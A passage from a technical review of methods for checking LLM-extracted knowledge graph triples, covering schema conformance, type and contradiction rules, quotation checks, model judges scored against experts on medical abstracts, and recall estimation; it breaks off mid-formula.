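Volvo Group's *Annual Report 2024*, the document that the researchers processed, has a convenient example. It puts adjusted operating income at "SEK 65,718 M (78,155)" and, two sentences later, the adjusted operating margin at "12.5% (14.0)". The figures in brackets are for the previous year. Euronews (2025) confirms this for income, which it gives as SEK 78.2 billion in 2023. Now join each of the two measures to each of the four numbers with the permitted relation *has_value*:

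| Subject | 65,718 | 78,155 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjusted operating income | right | 2023 figure | false | false |
| adjusted operating margin | false | false | right | 2023 figure |

If both statements fall in the same chunk, all eight triples pass. An extractor that returned them would score 100% for conformance and 0% for every kind of hallucination, but only two of the eight would be correct for 2024, a precision of 25%. None would reach the judge, because the search finds the subject and object of every triple.

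A model could easily mistake last year's figure for this year's, though no reasonably good model would return all eight. Reversed triples and wrong relations between the right entities also pass the check in the same way. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey, mentions models that mistook partial ownership of a company for an acquisition. Both company names would be in the text, and a financial schema would very likely permit *acquired*.

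Errors of this sort may well outnumber inventions. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) reports a hand audit of 32 triples that GPT-5 had extracted, all linked to failed fact checks. The audit compared the subject, relation and object of each triple with the source chunk. The source supported 80.2% of these parts, and only 4.2% were hallucinated. Distortion and over-generalisation were more common than invention. The sample is small and comes from a system designed to limit invention, but a search for strings missing from the source would have targeted the less common problem here.

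The *Text2KGBench* results also show that triples pass these checks much more often than they are correct. With Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, 83% of triples had a permitted relation, and the search found 83% of both subjects and objects. Precision against the answer key was 38%, which is probably too low because this key is incomplete too.

### A schema made from the document it tests

With the judge's corrections included, the KTH results look very good for the induced schemas:

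| Report | Extractor | Schema | Conformance | Subject not found | Object not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Gemini | handwritten | 100% | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| Volvo | Gemini | induced | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Volvo | Llama | handwritten | 92.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Volvo | Llama | induced | 100% | 1.2% | 0.54% |
| Elekta | Gemini | handwritten | 100% | 1.9% | 0.34% |
| Elekta | Gemini | induced | 100% | 0% | 0% |
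| Elekta | Llama | handwritten | 89.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Elekta | Llama | induced | 100% | 1.5% | 0.28% |

Wesslund and colleagues conclude that an induced schema keeps a model to the permitted relations more reliably than a static handwritten one. That much seems fair, since Llama stopped inventing relation names once it had an induced list. They say the induced schemas were also much smaller, which leaves a model fewer labels to confuse.

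But 100% conformance is weak evidence of the triples' quality. Gemini had already read every chunk and added a relation to the schema wherever it thought the text needed one. The extractor then read the same chunks with that list of relations in its prompt, so it had little reason to produce a relation outside the schema. In the extreme case, a schema that permitted every relation would give 100% for any output. If Gemini misread an ownership stake as an acquisition during induction, it could add *acquired* to the list, and the same misreading would conform during extraction.

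A schema is a more independent test if it comes from a source other than the report being checked. Only two rows meet this condition. Both apply the handwritten Volvo schema to the Elekta report, where Gemini scored 100% and Llama 89.4%. A fixed schema also makes companies easier to compare, because two separately induced schemas may use different names for the same relation, and a query written for one would then miss the facts in the other.

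The zeros for missing subjects and objects are harder to dismiss, because the induced schema does not directly affect the search of the text. A clearer set of relations may have helped, or Gemini may have extracted fewer or easier facts, which cannot be ruled out because the study did not measure recall.

### Rules about types, dates and contradictions

In *TRIAGE*, published in July 2026, TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues describe stronger checks that still need no gold-standard labels. Their schema compliance rate uses the strong version of conformance, which has rules about entity types as well as a list of relations. A second measure is how often triples break each rule, which helps show whether, for example, the objects of one relation are repeatedly wrong.

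*Text2KGBench* includes an error that a type rule could catch. Given a sentence about the film *Aparajito*, which won the Golden Lion at the Venice Film Festival, a model extracted (Aparajito, award_received, Venice Film Festival). Both names appear in the sentence and the schema permits the relation, but it also requires the object of *award_received* to be an award. A type rule would therefore reject the triple if the festival were labelled correctly. If the extractor assigns the types itself, it can mislabel the festival as an award, and the rule would then accept the triple.

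If the extractor attached the right units, a rule that income must be an amount of money and a margin must be a percentage would remove the four false triples from the eight about Volvo. Precision would rise from 25% to 50%. The 2023 figures would remain because they have the right type. Type rules would also miss the mistaken acquisition, because its subject and object are both companies.

A check for contradictions might catch the 2023 figures. Suppose that the schema allows one value of adjusted operating income per company per year. If the graph contains both 65,718 and 78,155 for 2024, a reasoner, which is a program that works out the consequences of such rules, will report a conflict. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues define the score as

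logical consistency = 1 − (triples involved in a conflict ÷ all triples).

The reasoner flags both triples as part of the conflict, although one is right, and it cannot identify which. If the extractor returned only 78,155, the reasoner would find no conflict. If the triples had no dates, a rule allowing only one value would flag two figures that are correct for different years.

*TRIAGE* presents a framework and a proof of concept, which used 108 synthetic questions to test measures of how well a system retrieves facts from an existing graph. The paper leaves testing of the extraction checks described here for later work on a collection with source documents, so it has no evidence yet on how closely compliance or consistency tracks the share of correct triples.

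Results from financial filings suggest that a full set of rules is harder to satisfy than a list of relations. Arun (2025), in *FinReflectKG*, reports that the best of three extraction methods, in which a model criticises and revises its own triples, reached 64.8% compliance with the full set. Sarin, Singh and Mehta (2026), in *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs*, report 99%, but their pipeline rejects candidates with the wrong entity types before they enter the graph, so the high score mostly shows that this filter was applied.

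Sarin and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock also store each figure with its reporting period, so that one year's value cannot overwrite another's. A second model, GPT-5.5, compared the graph with the filings and rated its factual accuracy at 97% and its temporal consistency at 95%. If the temporal score is right, about one in twenty of the dated entries checked had an error such as the wrong period, even though the pipeline was built to prevent confusion between years.

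### Asking for a quotation

Another option is to make the extractor supply a quotation for every triple. *TRIAGE* includes an evidence attribution rate, but it measures only the share of triples that have a quotation, so a model could score well by quoting anything. A program should at least confirm that each quotation appears in the source.

In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) checked values that a language model had extracted from descriptions of about 410,000 plant and animal species. The pipeline rejected any value whose quotation did not appear word for word in the source text, and any value outside the permitted list or range. The quotation test removed 1,025,226 values, about 15% of those the model proposed, while the list-or-range test removed only 9,546.

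A later check of the 5.4 million stored records with quotations found the exact quotation in the source text for only 90.1% of them, although the filter should have guaranteed a match for every record. Wang also states that an exact quotation may not support the value attached to it, though every quotation did in a separate audit of 100 records. A supported value may still be false, because another language model wrote the species descriptions.

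Searching for quotations has some of the same problems as searching for entities. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of quotations fell below 80% similarity to the source, but only 1.4% did once the researchers excluded those describing tables and figures. Annual reports contain many tables, so a failed match there may be a formatting problem. Approximate matching can also accept a wrong number, since changing one digit in a long sentence barely affects its similarity score.

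*GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a stricter design in which the model must quote the words for the subject, the relation and the object separately. A program searches the text for each exact quotation and asks the model for a correction if it can't find one. This would catch a relation with no basis in the text but not the 2023 income figure, because a model could quote "adjusted operating income", "amounted to" and "78,155", all from the same sentence.

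A stricter test is whether the quotation alone is enough to produce the fact again. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tests this for question answering. A model answers a question about a document and cites the lines that support its answer, then answers the question again from only those lines. Roughly half of the citations failed to reproduce the answer. Some of those answers may still have been correct but supported by poorly chosen lines, so a failure is a reason to check again, not proof of an error. For the Volvo triple, the model would see little more than the sentence with the two income figures on its second attempt. It might well return 65,718 this time, but it could also misread the brackets again.

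## Using a second model to judge facts from medical abstracts

Searching the source text for a triple's names or quotations misses errors that combine the right words in the wrong way, such as last year's income assigned to this year. Catching these errors requires reading the passage, and when there are millions of triples, another language model usually does this. This model, called the judge, receives the source text and the triple and judges whether the text supports the triple.

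*MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two judges to check facts extracted from abstracts in PubMed, a large index of medical papers. A tool first marked the genes, chemicals, diseases and other entities in each abstract. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, then linked pairs of entities with one of 12 relations, such as *Treat*, *Cause* or *Negative_Correlate*. This produced triples such as (NPPA, Negative_Correlate, Water), where NPPA is a gene. The model processed each abstract 50 times, and the researchers kept only the triples that appeared in at least 60% of the runs. That left 8.9 million triples from about 3.5 million abstracts.

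### Setting up a judge

The judges were GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, which come from different developers than the extractor. Each prompt contained a whole abstract and all the triples extracted from it, 2.4 on average. It also listed other names for each entity, so that the judge could connect "ANP" in an abstract with "NPPA" in a triple. The judge wrote an analysis of the triples and scored each one from 0 to 3.

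A score of 3 ("correct") requires that the abstract state or strongly support the relation, and that the relation type be precise. A score of 2 ("likely correct") means the connection is real and its direction is right, even if the relation type is not quite right. The lower scores are "likely incorrect" and "incorrect". Zhang and colleagues count a triple as valid if it scores 2 or more, so their validity rate is the share of triples that are at least roughly right. A judge could reasonably accept (drug, Associate, disease) when the abstract reports that the drug cures the disease, but someone searching the graph for treatments would miss that triple.

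In *FinReflectKG - EvalBench*, a benchmark for facts from US company filings, Dimino, Arun and colleagues (2025) had the judge give a 1 or 0 first, then a reason of up to 15 words. They cite research on other tasks in which long reasoning before the answer led models off topic. *MedKGent* asks for the analysis first. Neither paper tests both orders on the same triples, so it is hard to tell which is better for this task.

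An older alternative is an entailment model, a much smaller classifier trained on pairs of sentences to estimate whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a triple, a program turns it into a sentence, such as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics", and supplies the source text as the premise. This takes little compute, and the same input normally gets the same answer. But the training data determines what the classifier counts as implication, so the user can't specify that *Negative_Correlate* has a particular meaning in this schema or that imprecise relations should pass. Sentences made from triples by a template also tend to be odd ("NPPA negatively correlates with water"), unlike most of the classifier's training data.

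### Pass rates and expert agreement

The judges scored all 83,438 triples from a random 1% of the abstracts. GPT-4.1 rated 85.4% of them valid, and DeepSeek-v3 rated 88.1% valid. The sample is so large that sampling adds almost no uncertainty to these rates. Both models judged the same triples, so the gap of 2.7 points, or about 2,200 triples, comes entirely from differences between the judges.

The rate was around 90% for most relations. It was somewhat lower for *Negative_Correlate*, which pulls the average down because it is the second most common relation in the finished graph. The schema may be part of the reason. It defines *Negative_Correlate*, *Inhibit* and *Prevent* in the same words, as holding when "the status of the two entities tends to be opposite", and separates them only by direction and by the types of entity they usually join, so an extractor could easily pick the wrong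 one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Inhibit* and *Prevent* have the same problem and the paper does not identify them as weak.

Experts with doctoral training in AI and medicine scored a smaller sample using the same scale. In an earlier version of the paper, three experts each reviewed 1,060 triples from 400 abstracts, and each rated more than 86% valid. In a revised version, two experts reviewed 2,767 triples from 1,000 abstracts. The agreement figures below are from the three-expert check.

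Measured against an expert's labels, both judges scored about 95% on precision, recall and F1. Precision here is the share of triples the judge accepted that the expert also accepted, and recall is the share of triples the expert accepted that the judge also accepted. The scores are high partly because 86% of the triples were valid. A program that answered "valid" every time would have had a precision of 86%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 92.5%.

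### How many bad triples the judges caught

The paper does not give the share of expert-rejected triples that the judges also rejected, but it follows approximately from the other numbers. Let π be the share of triples that the expert accepts, P the judge's precision and R its recall. Then

share of bad triples caught = 1 − [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [R(1 − P) ÷ P].

For 1,000 triples, with π at 86% and both P and R at 95%, the verdicts divide as follows:

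| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 817 | 43 |
| Judge rejects | 43 | 97 |

The judge catches 97 of the 140 bad triples, or 69%. This share is sensitive to rounding. It would fall to 55% if the expert accepted 90% of the triples instead of 86%, and rise to 75% if precision and recall were both 96%. "About two thirds" is a fair summary, but anything from half to three quarters would fit the published figures.

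The kappa scores support the same conclusion. The program that always answers "valid" would score 0, while the table above gives a kappa of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues report values above 0.6 for eight of the ten pairs among their five raters (three experts and two models). The other two pairs, at 0.57 and 0.54, were the second expert with each of the other experts. So each model agreed with every expert better than the second expert agreed with either colleague.

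That affects how bad a catch rate of two thirds is. If the kappas refer to the valid-or-not labels and two experts each accept 86% of triples, a kappa of 0.54 means that each expert rejects only about 61% of the triples the other rejects. A judge that catches 69% of the bad triples is then doing about as well as another expert would. Many of the 43 bad triples it let through are presumably borderline cases rather than plain errors. It would help if the experts settled their disagreements by discussion and the judges were then scored against the settled labels, with separate results for clear errors.

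A similar calculation works for *SAC-KG* (2024), which extracted facts about rice. Twenty volunteers who had doctorates or were graduate students filled in questionnaires with 100 pairs of a text and its triples, and GPT-4 also judged the triples. Against the human labels, GPT-4 had a precision of 90.6%, a recall of 95.1% and a kappa "above 0.6". If the kappa was between 0.60 and 0.65, the volunteers accepted roughly 80% of the triples and GPT-4 caught a little over 60% of those they rejected. The catch rate is nearly the same even though the field is different and the judge is older.

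These judges resemble the hypothetical one in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of correct triples and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. They are useful as filters. Dropping everything the judge rejects would raise the precision of the medical triples from 86% to 95%, but would also discard one in twenty good triples. If the same rates held for all 8.9 million triples, the number of bad ones would fall from about 1.2 million to about 380,000. The pass rate of 86% is also an accurate estimate of the original precision, but only because the two kinds of error again cancel out.

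The validity rate also describes the extracted triples rather than the finished graph. When many abstracts yield the same triple, the graph stores it once, and when they yield different relations for one pair of entities, a model picks one and drops the others. These steps reduced 8.9 million triples to 3.0 million. A well-known fact that appears in a hundred abstracts counts a hundred times in the validity rate but only once in the graph. If well-known facts are easier to extract correctly, which seems likely, the graph could be less accurate than the validity rate suggests. But choosing between conflicting relations may remove some errors. Judging a sample of triples from the graph would show how accurate it is.

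### Letting the judge accept general truths

Zhang and colleagues tell the judge to rely on the abstract. On the diabetes graphs built by Belova and colleagues, a judge's score changed by 16 points when the prompt also allowed general truths. The two nearly identical prompts tell the judge to accept a triple only if the relation fits the two entities, the text supports the triple, and the triple adds something medically meaningful. The looser prompt adds a sentence allowing statements that are "factual and general truth", as long as they don't contradict the text. Under that prompt, a judge could accept a triple about the Nobel Prize in Chemistry from a sentence that mentions only the physics prize.

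The effect of that sentence depends on who built the graph. The researchers compared four: one from Qwen3-32B, one from its smaller relative Qwen3-14B, one from Grok 4 Fast, and one from GraphMERT, a model with only 80 million parameters that they had trained on diabetes abstracts. These are the shares of triples accepted before any cleaning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Graph built by | Text only | General truths allowed | Change |
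|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 48.1% | +7.9 |
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 72.2% | +2.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 79.7% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.4% | 45.7% | −0.7 |

Belova and colleagues interpret the large rise for Qwen3-32B's own graph as a sign that the model drew on its background knowledge when it extracted the triples. That makes sense, and it suggests an easy check, which is to run both prompts and look at the triples whose verdict changes. Many of them should be facts that the extractor took from its background knowledge rather than from the text.

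A consistent judge should never accept fewer triples when the prompt permits more, yet in the last row the judge accepted about 700 fewer of the 100,000. The difference is small, but it means the added sentence also affected verdicts it should not have changed.

The missing verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other judge, are a more practical problem, because the published score treats them as rejections. Leaving them out changes the order of the graphs:

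| Graph built by | No verdict | Accepted, share of all triples | Accepted, share of triples with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | 2.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.7% | 73.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.2% | 49.1% | 54.1% |

These figures are for the text-only prompt. GraphMERT scores higher than Grok by the published measure but nine points lower by the other. Neither measure is clearly right, since Gemini may have failed to answer on the harder triples. Nearly a fifth of the verdicts on Grok's graph are missing, far more than the gap between the two graphs' scores. Anyone using a model as a judge should report missing verdicts separately and run those items again.

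### Judging a triple without any text

Belova and colleagues also ran a check in which the judge saw only a list of triples and marked each as valid, invalid or "maybe". They wanted to find triples that misuse the schema, such as a receptor that is *part of* a biological process. Because the judge didn't see the source text, this check can't show whether the text supports a triple. However, the researchers included triples from UMLS, a large reference collection of medical vocabularies, which allows a test that the other checks in this section lack.

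Qwen3-32B accepted 53.4% of the UMLS triples and rejected 34.7%. Gemini accepted 82.5%, rejected 1.1%, and answered "maybe" for nearly all the rest. It is unlikely that a third of the relations in a standard medical reference are invalid. Some may look wrong out of context because medical vocabularies use terms like *has finding site* in special ways that the prompt did not explain. Qwen accepted 43.0% of the triples in its own graph. That figure can't be the share of valid triples in any ordinary sense, because Qwen accepted only ten points more of a curated reference.

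Gemini was too lenient. It marked just 0.3% of Qwen3-32B's triples invalid, although they included (diabetes, has_method, mammography) and others about as bad. The other judge marked 31.4% of the same graph invalid. Testing a judge on some triples known to be good and some deliberately spoiled would cheaply reveal whether it is too strict or too lenient.

### Small judges that count relations

The least encouraging results come from Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*. They tested eight small or inexpensive models as judges, including GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, on three collections of biomedical text covering drugs and their side effects, drugs and their targets, and interactions between drugs. The judges were given the text, an extractor's answer and the gold-standard relations.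 Even so, most matched the human result less than half the time. The best, GPT-4o-Mini, matched it 48% to 59% of the time, depending on the collection.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 95% from *MedKGent*. Laskar and colleagues asked the judge to count the relations in the extractor's whole answer and how many of them were correct, rather than give a verdict on each triple. A judge scored a point only if both counts exactly matched the human's. Suppose a judge agrees with the human on 91.4% of individual triples, as in the table of 1,000 above. If the errors are independent, the chance that it agrees on all six triples in a six-triple answer is 0.914⁶, or 58%. Opposite errors can cancel in a count, which raises the chance of a match a little, but a judge that miscounts the total loses the point regardless. So a judge about as good as those in *MedKGent* could easily score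 near 60% on this measure.

Several of the published mistakes are disagreements about how to count. In one case, an extractor listed the same six side effects for each of two chemicals. The human annotators counted 12 relations, of which 8 were correct, and GPT-4o-Mini counted 6, of which 5 were correct. In another, the extractor listed "Thiopentone and propofol" as a pair of drugs that cause delirium. The humans counted two relations, one of them correct, while the judge counted one relation and marked it wrong. Laskar and colleagues blame a limited grasp of biomedical terms, but a judge that knows what propofol is could still treat the pair as a single item.

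Other mistakes are real failures of judgement. For example, a judge did not recognise that the extractor's "dexamethasone" matched the abbreviation "dex" in the gold relation, although a judge is supposed to be better at recognising such matches than a program that compares strings.

If counting is much of the trouble, tidier answers should help, and they did. Laskar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo extract the relations twice, once as free text and once as JSON, a format in which each relation is a separate labelled record. They put the average gain at about 15%. The 24 comparisons in their results (eight judges on three collections) average out to a gain of 10.6 percentage points, and the gain is very uneven:

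| Collection | Average accuracy, free text | Average accuracy, JSON | Best judge, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and side effects | 38.8% | 62.2% | 70.2% |
| Drug interactions | 36.1% | 40.6% | 53.9% |
| Drugs and targets | 47.2% | 51.1% | 72.4% |

For side effects, the typical error was also smaller with JSON. The root mean squared error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) was around 2.7 for most judges with free text, but below 1 for six of the eight with JSON. A judge that gets one of the two counts wrong by one has an error of 0.71 on that answer, so many of the remaining errors must have been small.

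The researchers also tried one judge, GPT-4o, without the gold relations, as anyone without an answer key would have to. On the JSON answers about side effects, it had an error of 1.53, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o-Mini, a smaller model that was given the gold relations. GPT-4o did worse by this measure, but the human counts also relied on the gold relations. If the text supported a relation missing from them, GPT-4o would have been penalised for accepting it, so part of its larger error may come from gaps in the gold relations.

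Training improved the judges' agreement with human counts more than tidying did. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B matched the human counts on drug targets 61.8% of the time. After training on 500 human-scored answers from a different collection, about side effects, it matched them 75.8% of the time, more often than any commercial judge in the test. Phi-3.5-Mini, which is half the size, improved from 36.9% to 69.5%. The training examples did not cover drug targets, so the models probably learned the counting conventions more than any pharmacology. The researchers left BioMistral-7B, a model with specialised biomedical training, out of the results because it followed the instructions so poorly.

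All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers sold or released them as budget options, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a current frontier model. But a better model will not remove the ambiguity about what counts as one relation, because that ambiguity is in the instructions. The simplest fix is to ask for one verdict per triple and count the verdicts with a program.

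### Leniency, self-preference and wording

Model judges have shown several biases in other tasks. Dimino and colleagues list a tendency to approve too much, favour whatever comes first, reward persuasive phrasing, and change the verdict when the prompt changes. Models may also rate their own output too highly, a bias called self-preference. There is less evidence on judging extracted triples, and some of it is unexpected.

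The diabetes graphs show no sign of self-preference. Qwen3-32B accepted 40.2% of its own triples and 79.4% of Grok's, and it judged its own triples more harshly than Gemini did. This result covers only one model and doesn't rule out shared errors. A model that misinterprets *has_finding_site* when extracting may make the same mistake when judging, even if it doesn't favour its own output. Using a judge from another family, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution against both problems, though models from different families can still make the same mistakes. Some projects therefore use a panel of several models.

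The evidence that judges are lenient towards vague triples is better. On the text-only prompt, both judges scored Qwen3-14B's graph above Qwen3-32B's, by 6 points with Qwen as the judge and 13 with Gemini. After examining the triples, Belova and colleagues concluded that the smaller model's graph was no better. It often contained short, generic objects such as "disease" or "complication", which a judge can accept as compatible with almost any medical text. The larger model attempted more specific facts and lost points when it got them wrong. In the check without text, which depends more on whether the relation fits, the larger model scored higher (43.0% versus 31.8%).

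*FinReflectKG - EvalBench* scores vagueness separately. Its judge, again Qwen3-32B, rates each triple for faithfulness to the text and for "precision", which here means being clear and specific. The most faithful extraction method scored 87.3% for faithfulness but only 56.1% for precision, so a single score for support would have hidden many triples with vague subjects like "Company". The two criteria overlap, though. One worked example in the prompt marks a "$2Billion deal" as imprecise because the text has $1 billion, which is surely a question of faithfulness.

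The same prompt includes instructions against four biases. The judge must answer 0 when in doubt, use nothing beyond the text, and ignore the position of a sentence and the length of a triple. It also sees examples for each criterion and runs at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness. (Laskar and colleagues ran their judges at 1.0, which may have made them less accurate.) Dimino and colleagues conclude that judges with such controls are a reliable alternative to human annotation. However, the paper has no human labels to compare with and no run without the controls, so it is not evidence that the instructions work. The instructions still take almost no effort to include, and the ban on outside knowledge makes clear which definition of correctness applies.

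Instructing the judge to answer 0 when in doubt can make it better at filtering out bad triples but worse at estimating the share that are good. The judge in the table of 1,000 triples accepts 95% of the good ones and 31% of the bad ones. Suppose the instruction lowers these rates to 88% and 15%. The judge then rejects 119 of the 140 bad triples, up from 97, and 97% of the triples it accepts are correct, up from 95%. But its pass rate falls from 86%, which matches the true share of good triples, to 78%. A sample of human labels can be used to correct this estimate.

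## Estimating how many facts were missed

All the checks so far start from a triple in the output, so they can't detect facts that the extractor missed. A graph could pass every check while leaving out half the facts in the text. Extractors may also differ more in how many facts they miss than in how many they get wrong. In a 2026 benchmark on long documents, the data company micro1 found similarly high precision across systems, but recall ranged from 49% to 99.6%.

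*LKD-KGC* uses a count of true triples per document in place of recall, but the two measures may rank extractors differently. The paper ran four methods on the manuals for a monitoring program, where it used this count, and on 15 documents from Re-DocRED, where it could measure recall against a key. These are the results with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Method | True triples per manual page | Recall on Re-DocRED |
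|---|---|---|
| LKD-KGC | 65.3 | 27.1% |
| EDC | 62.4 | 16.5% |
| AutoKG | 34.5 | 16.9% |
| KBTE | 24.2 | 22.0% |

LKD-KGC ranks first on both, but the order of the other three is reversed. The different documents may explain some of this. However, EDC works sentence by sentence, so it may extract a fact again each time a document repeats it, which could raise the count.

An estimate of recall needs some stand-in for the full list of facts. The cheapest is the text itself.

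### Matching the text with the graph

Lermanda, Ojeda and Reutter, in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction from Text Without Supervision*, propose a score called Bidirectional Graph Similarity, or BIGS, which needs no labels or training. A program rewrites each triple as a sentence, so that (tablets, treat, migraine) becomes "The tablets treat migraine". It then compares the embeddings of these sentences with those of the document's sentences.

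The comparison runs in both directions. Looking for a document sentence that resembles each triple is a rough test of support, and looking for a triple that resembles each document sentence is a rough test of coverage. Suppose a leaflet has three sentences and the extractor returned two triples, with these invented similarities:

| Sentence in the leaflet | (tablets, treat, migraine) | (tablets, may cause, nausea) | Best match |
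|---|---|---|---|
| These tablets treat migraine. | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| They may cause nausea. | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Do not take them with alcohol. | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Averaging the last column gives a simple coverage score of 0.72. The best matches for the two triples are 0.95 and 0.85, so the average support score is 0.90. The harmonic mean of coverage and support, calculated like F1, is 0.80. The low value in the last row indicates that the triples omit the warning about alcohol.

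Lermanda and colleagues tested BIGS on several document collections and found that its scores correlated strongly with metrics that use an answer key. The scores were also robust to changes in how they divided the text and turned triples into sentences. This is good evidence for using BIGS to compare extractors on the same documents, but the score isn't the percentage of facts found. A measure that was 20 points too high for every graph would still correlate perfectly with the true percentage. The answer keys may also lack many facts, as DocRED's did.

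A sentence is also a coarse unit for counting facts. The Marie Curie sentence contains at least five, but a single triple about the physics prize might be similar enough to it for the whole sentence to be counted as covered.

A high similarity score can also hide an extraction error. If a leaflet states "These tablets do not contain lactose" and the extractor returns (tablets, contain, lactose), the triple uses nearly the same words as the sentence. Many embedding models would rate the two as very similar, so the sentence would look covered although the graph contains the opposite. The same could happen if a triple gave Volvo's operating income as 78,155 instead of 65,718. *Semantic-KG* (2025) describes a test that makes small changes to the facts in a graph, generates text from both versions, and checks whether a similarity measure detects the difference. Testing an embedding model on a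 few dozen altered negations and numbers would show whether it is safe to use on a given collection.

### Listing the facts first

Another approach is to list the facts in the text and look for each one in the graph. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, by Dejl, Barry and colleagues, studies two versions of this idea for finding omissions in generated text. One breaks a text into single statements and uses an entailment model to find the missing ones. The other generates question-answer pairs and compares the answers that different sources give. A question about Volvo's 2024 operating income would expose the wrong number, because the report and the graph would give different answers.

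Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *KGGen*, used a list of facts to build the MINE benchmark, short for Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges. A language model wrote 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, on topics from history to psychology. A model then listed 15 facts from each article, and the researchers checked by hand that the article contained them. To look for a fact in an extractor's graph, a program takes three steps:

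1. It uses embeddings to find the nodes most similar to the fact.
2. It collects the nodes within two relations of those, together with their relations.
3. It gives them to a judge, which answers 1 if the fact follows from this material alone and 0 if not.

The score for an article is the share of its 15 facts that get a 1. The researchers' extractor, KGGen, averaged 66.1% using GPT-4o. Microsoft's GraphRAG averaged 47.8%, and OpenIE, an extractor from 2015, averaged 29.8%. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) later reported 83% for a new method with GPT-4o, and 73% for KGGen with a Claude model. Current models would probably score higher.

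One published example shows how lenient the judge can be. The listed fact is "Decentralization provides users with more control over their funds in cryptocurrencies." KGGen's graph had (cryptocurrencies, are, decentralized) and (cryptocurrencies, provide control over, funds), and the judge returned 1, although neither triple attributes the control to decentralization, which is the point of the fact. Conversely, a fact in the graph counts as missing if the search doesn't reach it. MINE also doesn't penalise false triples, so it needs a separate measure of precision.

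The choice of facts probably matters more. The article on cryptocurrencies has 28 sentences, and one of them gives both the year Bitcoin was created and its creator's name, so 15 facts can't cover everything. A random sample of 15 would be fine, but a model chose these, and its choices may well be skewed toward prominent facts that are easy to extract. Suppose an article has 40 facts, and an extractor finds 12 of the 15 on the list but only 10 of the other 25, which are mostly dates, conditions and exceptions. Its score is 80%, but its true recall is 22/40, or 55%.

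Checking the list by hand removes invented facts but doesn't add the ones the model left out. If the same model writes the list and extracts the triples, it may overlook the same facts both times, so they won't be counted as missing. Having a different model list the facts in every sentence should reduce both problems. Another reason for caution is that a model wrote the articles, and facts are likely to be easier to extract from such prose than from a drug leaflet or an annual report full of tables.

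Short lists are still useful for finding weak spots. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), an extractor recovered 34 of 40 selected facts, or 85%. Even if those 40 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 94%. But four of the six omissions were in history and none were in geography or biology, so a user could check history next.

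An existing database can also supply the list. *WikiCausal* (2024) takes the causal relations already in Wikidata and measures how many of them an extractor finds in Wikipedia articles. It argues that this gives a good estimate of recall because the articles describe most of these relations. Relations that the articles don't describe make recall look too low. Recall could also look too high, because a relation already in Wikidata is probably better known than average, and a language model may produce it from its training data rather than from the article.

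Some researchers instead test whether a system can answer questions using the graph. This can reveal missing facts only if the system doesn't also have the source text. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* compared its graphs with KGGen's on questions about Wikipedia. Without the text, its graphs scored 70.7% and KGGen's 60.7%. Adding the text raised the scores to 83.9% and 82.2%, so the text made up for most of what KGGen's graphs lacked.

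### Estimating the total from two extractors

A second extractor can also reveal gaps. Wang, Wang and Lepage (2025), in *Dual-Perspective Evaluation of Knowledge Graphs for Graph-to-Text Generation*, give two models a text and the entities in its graph, and ask each model for links between them. Their score is

existing links ÷ (existing links + new links from both models + 0.75 × new links from only one).

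In the paper's example, a graph has two links. Both models propose the same two new links, and one model proposes a third, so the score is 2 ÷ 4.75, or 0.42. A wrong proposal lowers the score as much as a correct one does. The method also can't detect a missing entity, or a missing link that neither model proposes.

One way to estimate how many facts were missed is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* gives the example of a biologist who catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of a later catch have marks, the seven were probably about 40% of all the fish, so there are about 17.

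For extraction, let *N* be the unknown number of facts in the text. Extractor A finds each fact with probability *p*, and extractor B finds each with probability *q*. If their successes are independent, the expected counts are:

- A finds *Np* facts.
- B finds *Nq* facts.
- Both find the same *Npq* facts.

Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third leaves *N*. So the estimated total is

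(facts found by A × facts found by B) ÷ facts found by both.

If A finds 80 correct facts and B finds 70, with 56 in common, the estimated total is 80 × 70 ÷ 56 = 100. Together they found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different facts, so the recall of the combined set is about 94%. A found 56 of B's 70 facts, or 80%, so if B's facts are a fair sample of all the facts, A's own recall is also about 80%.

The weak point is independence. A fact that is hard for one language model, because it is in a table or depends on a pronoun three sentences back, is probably hard for another as well. If the two successes have a covariance of *c*, the expected overlap becomes *N*(*pq* + *c*), and the estimated total becomes roughly

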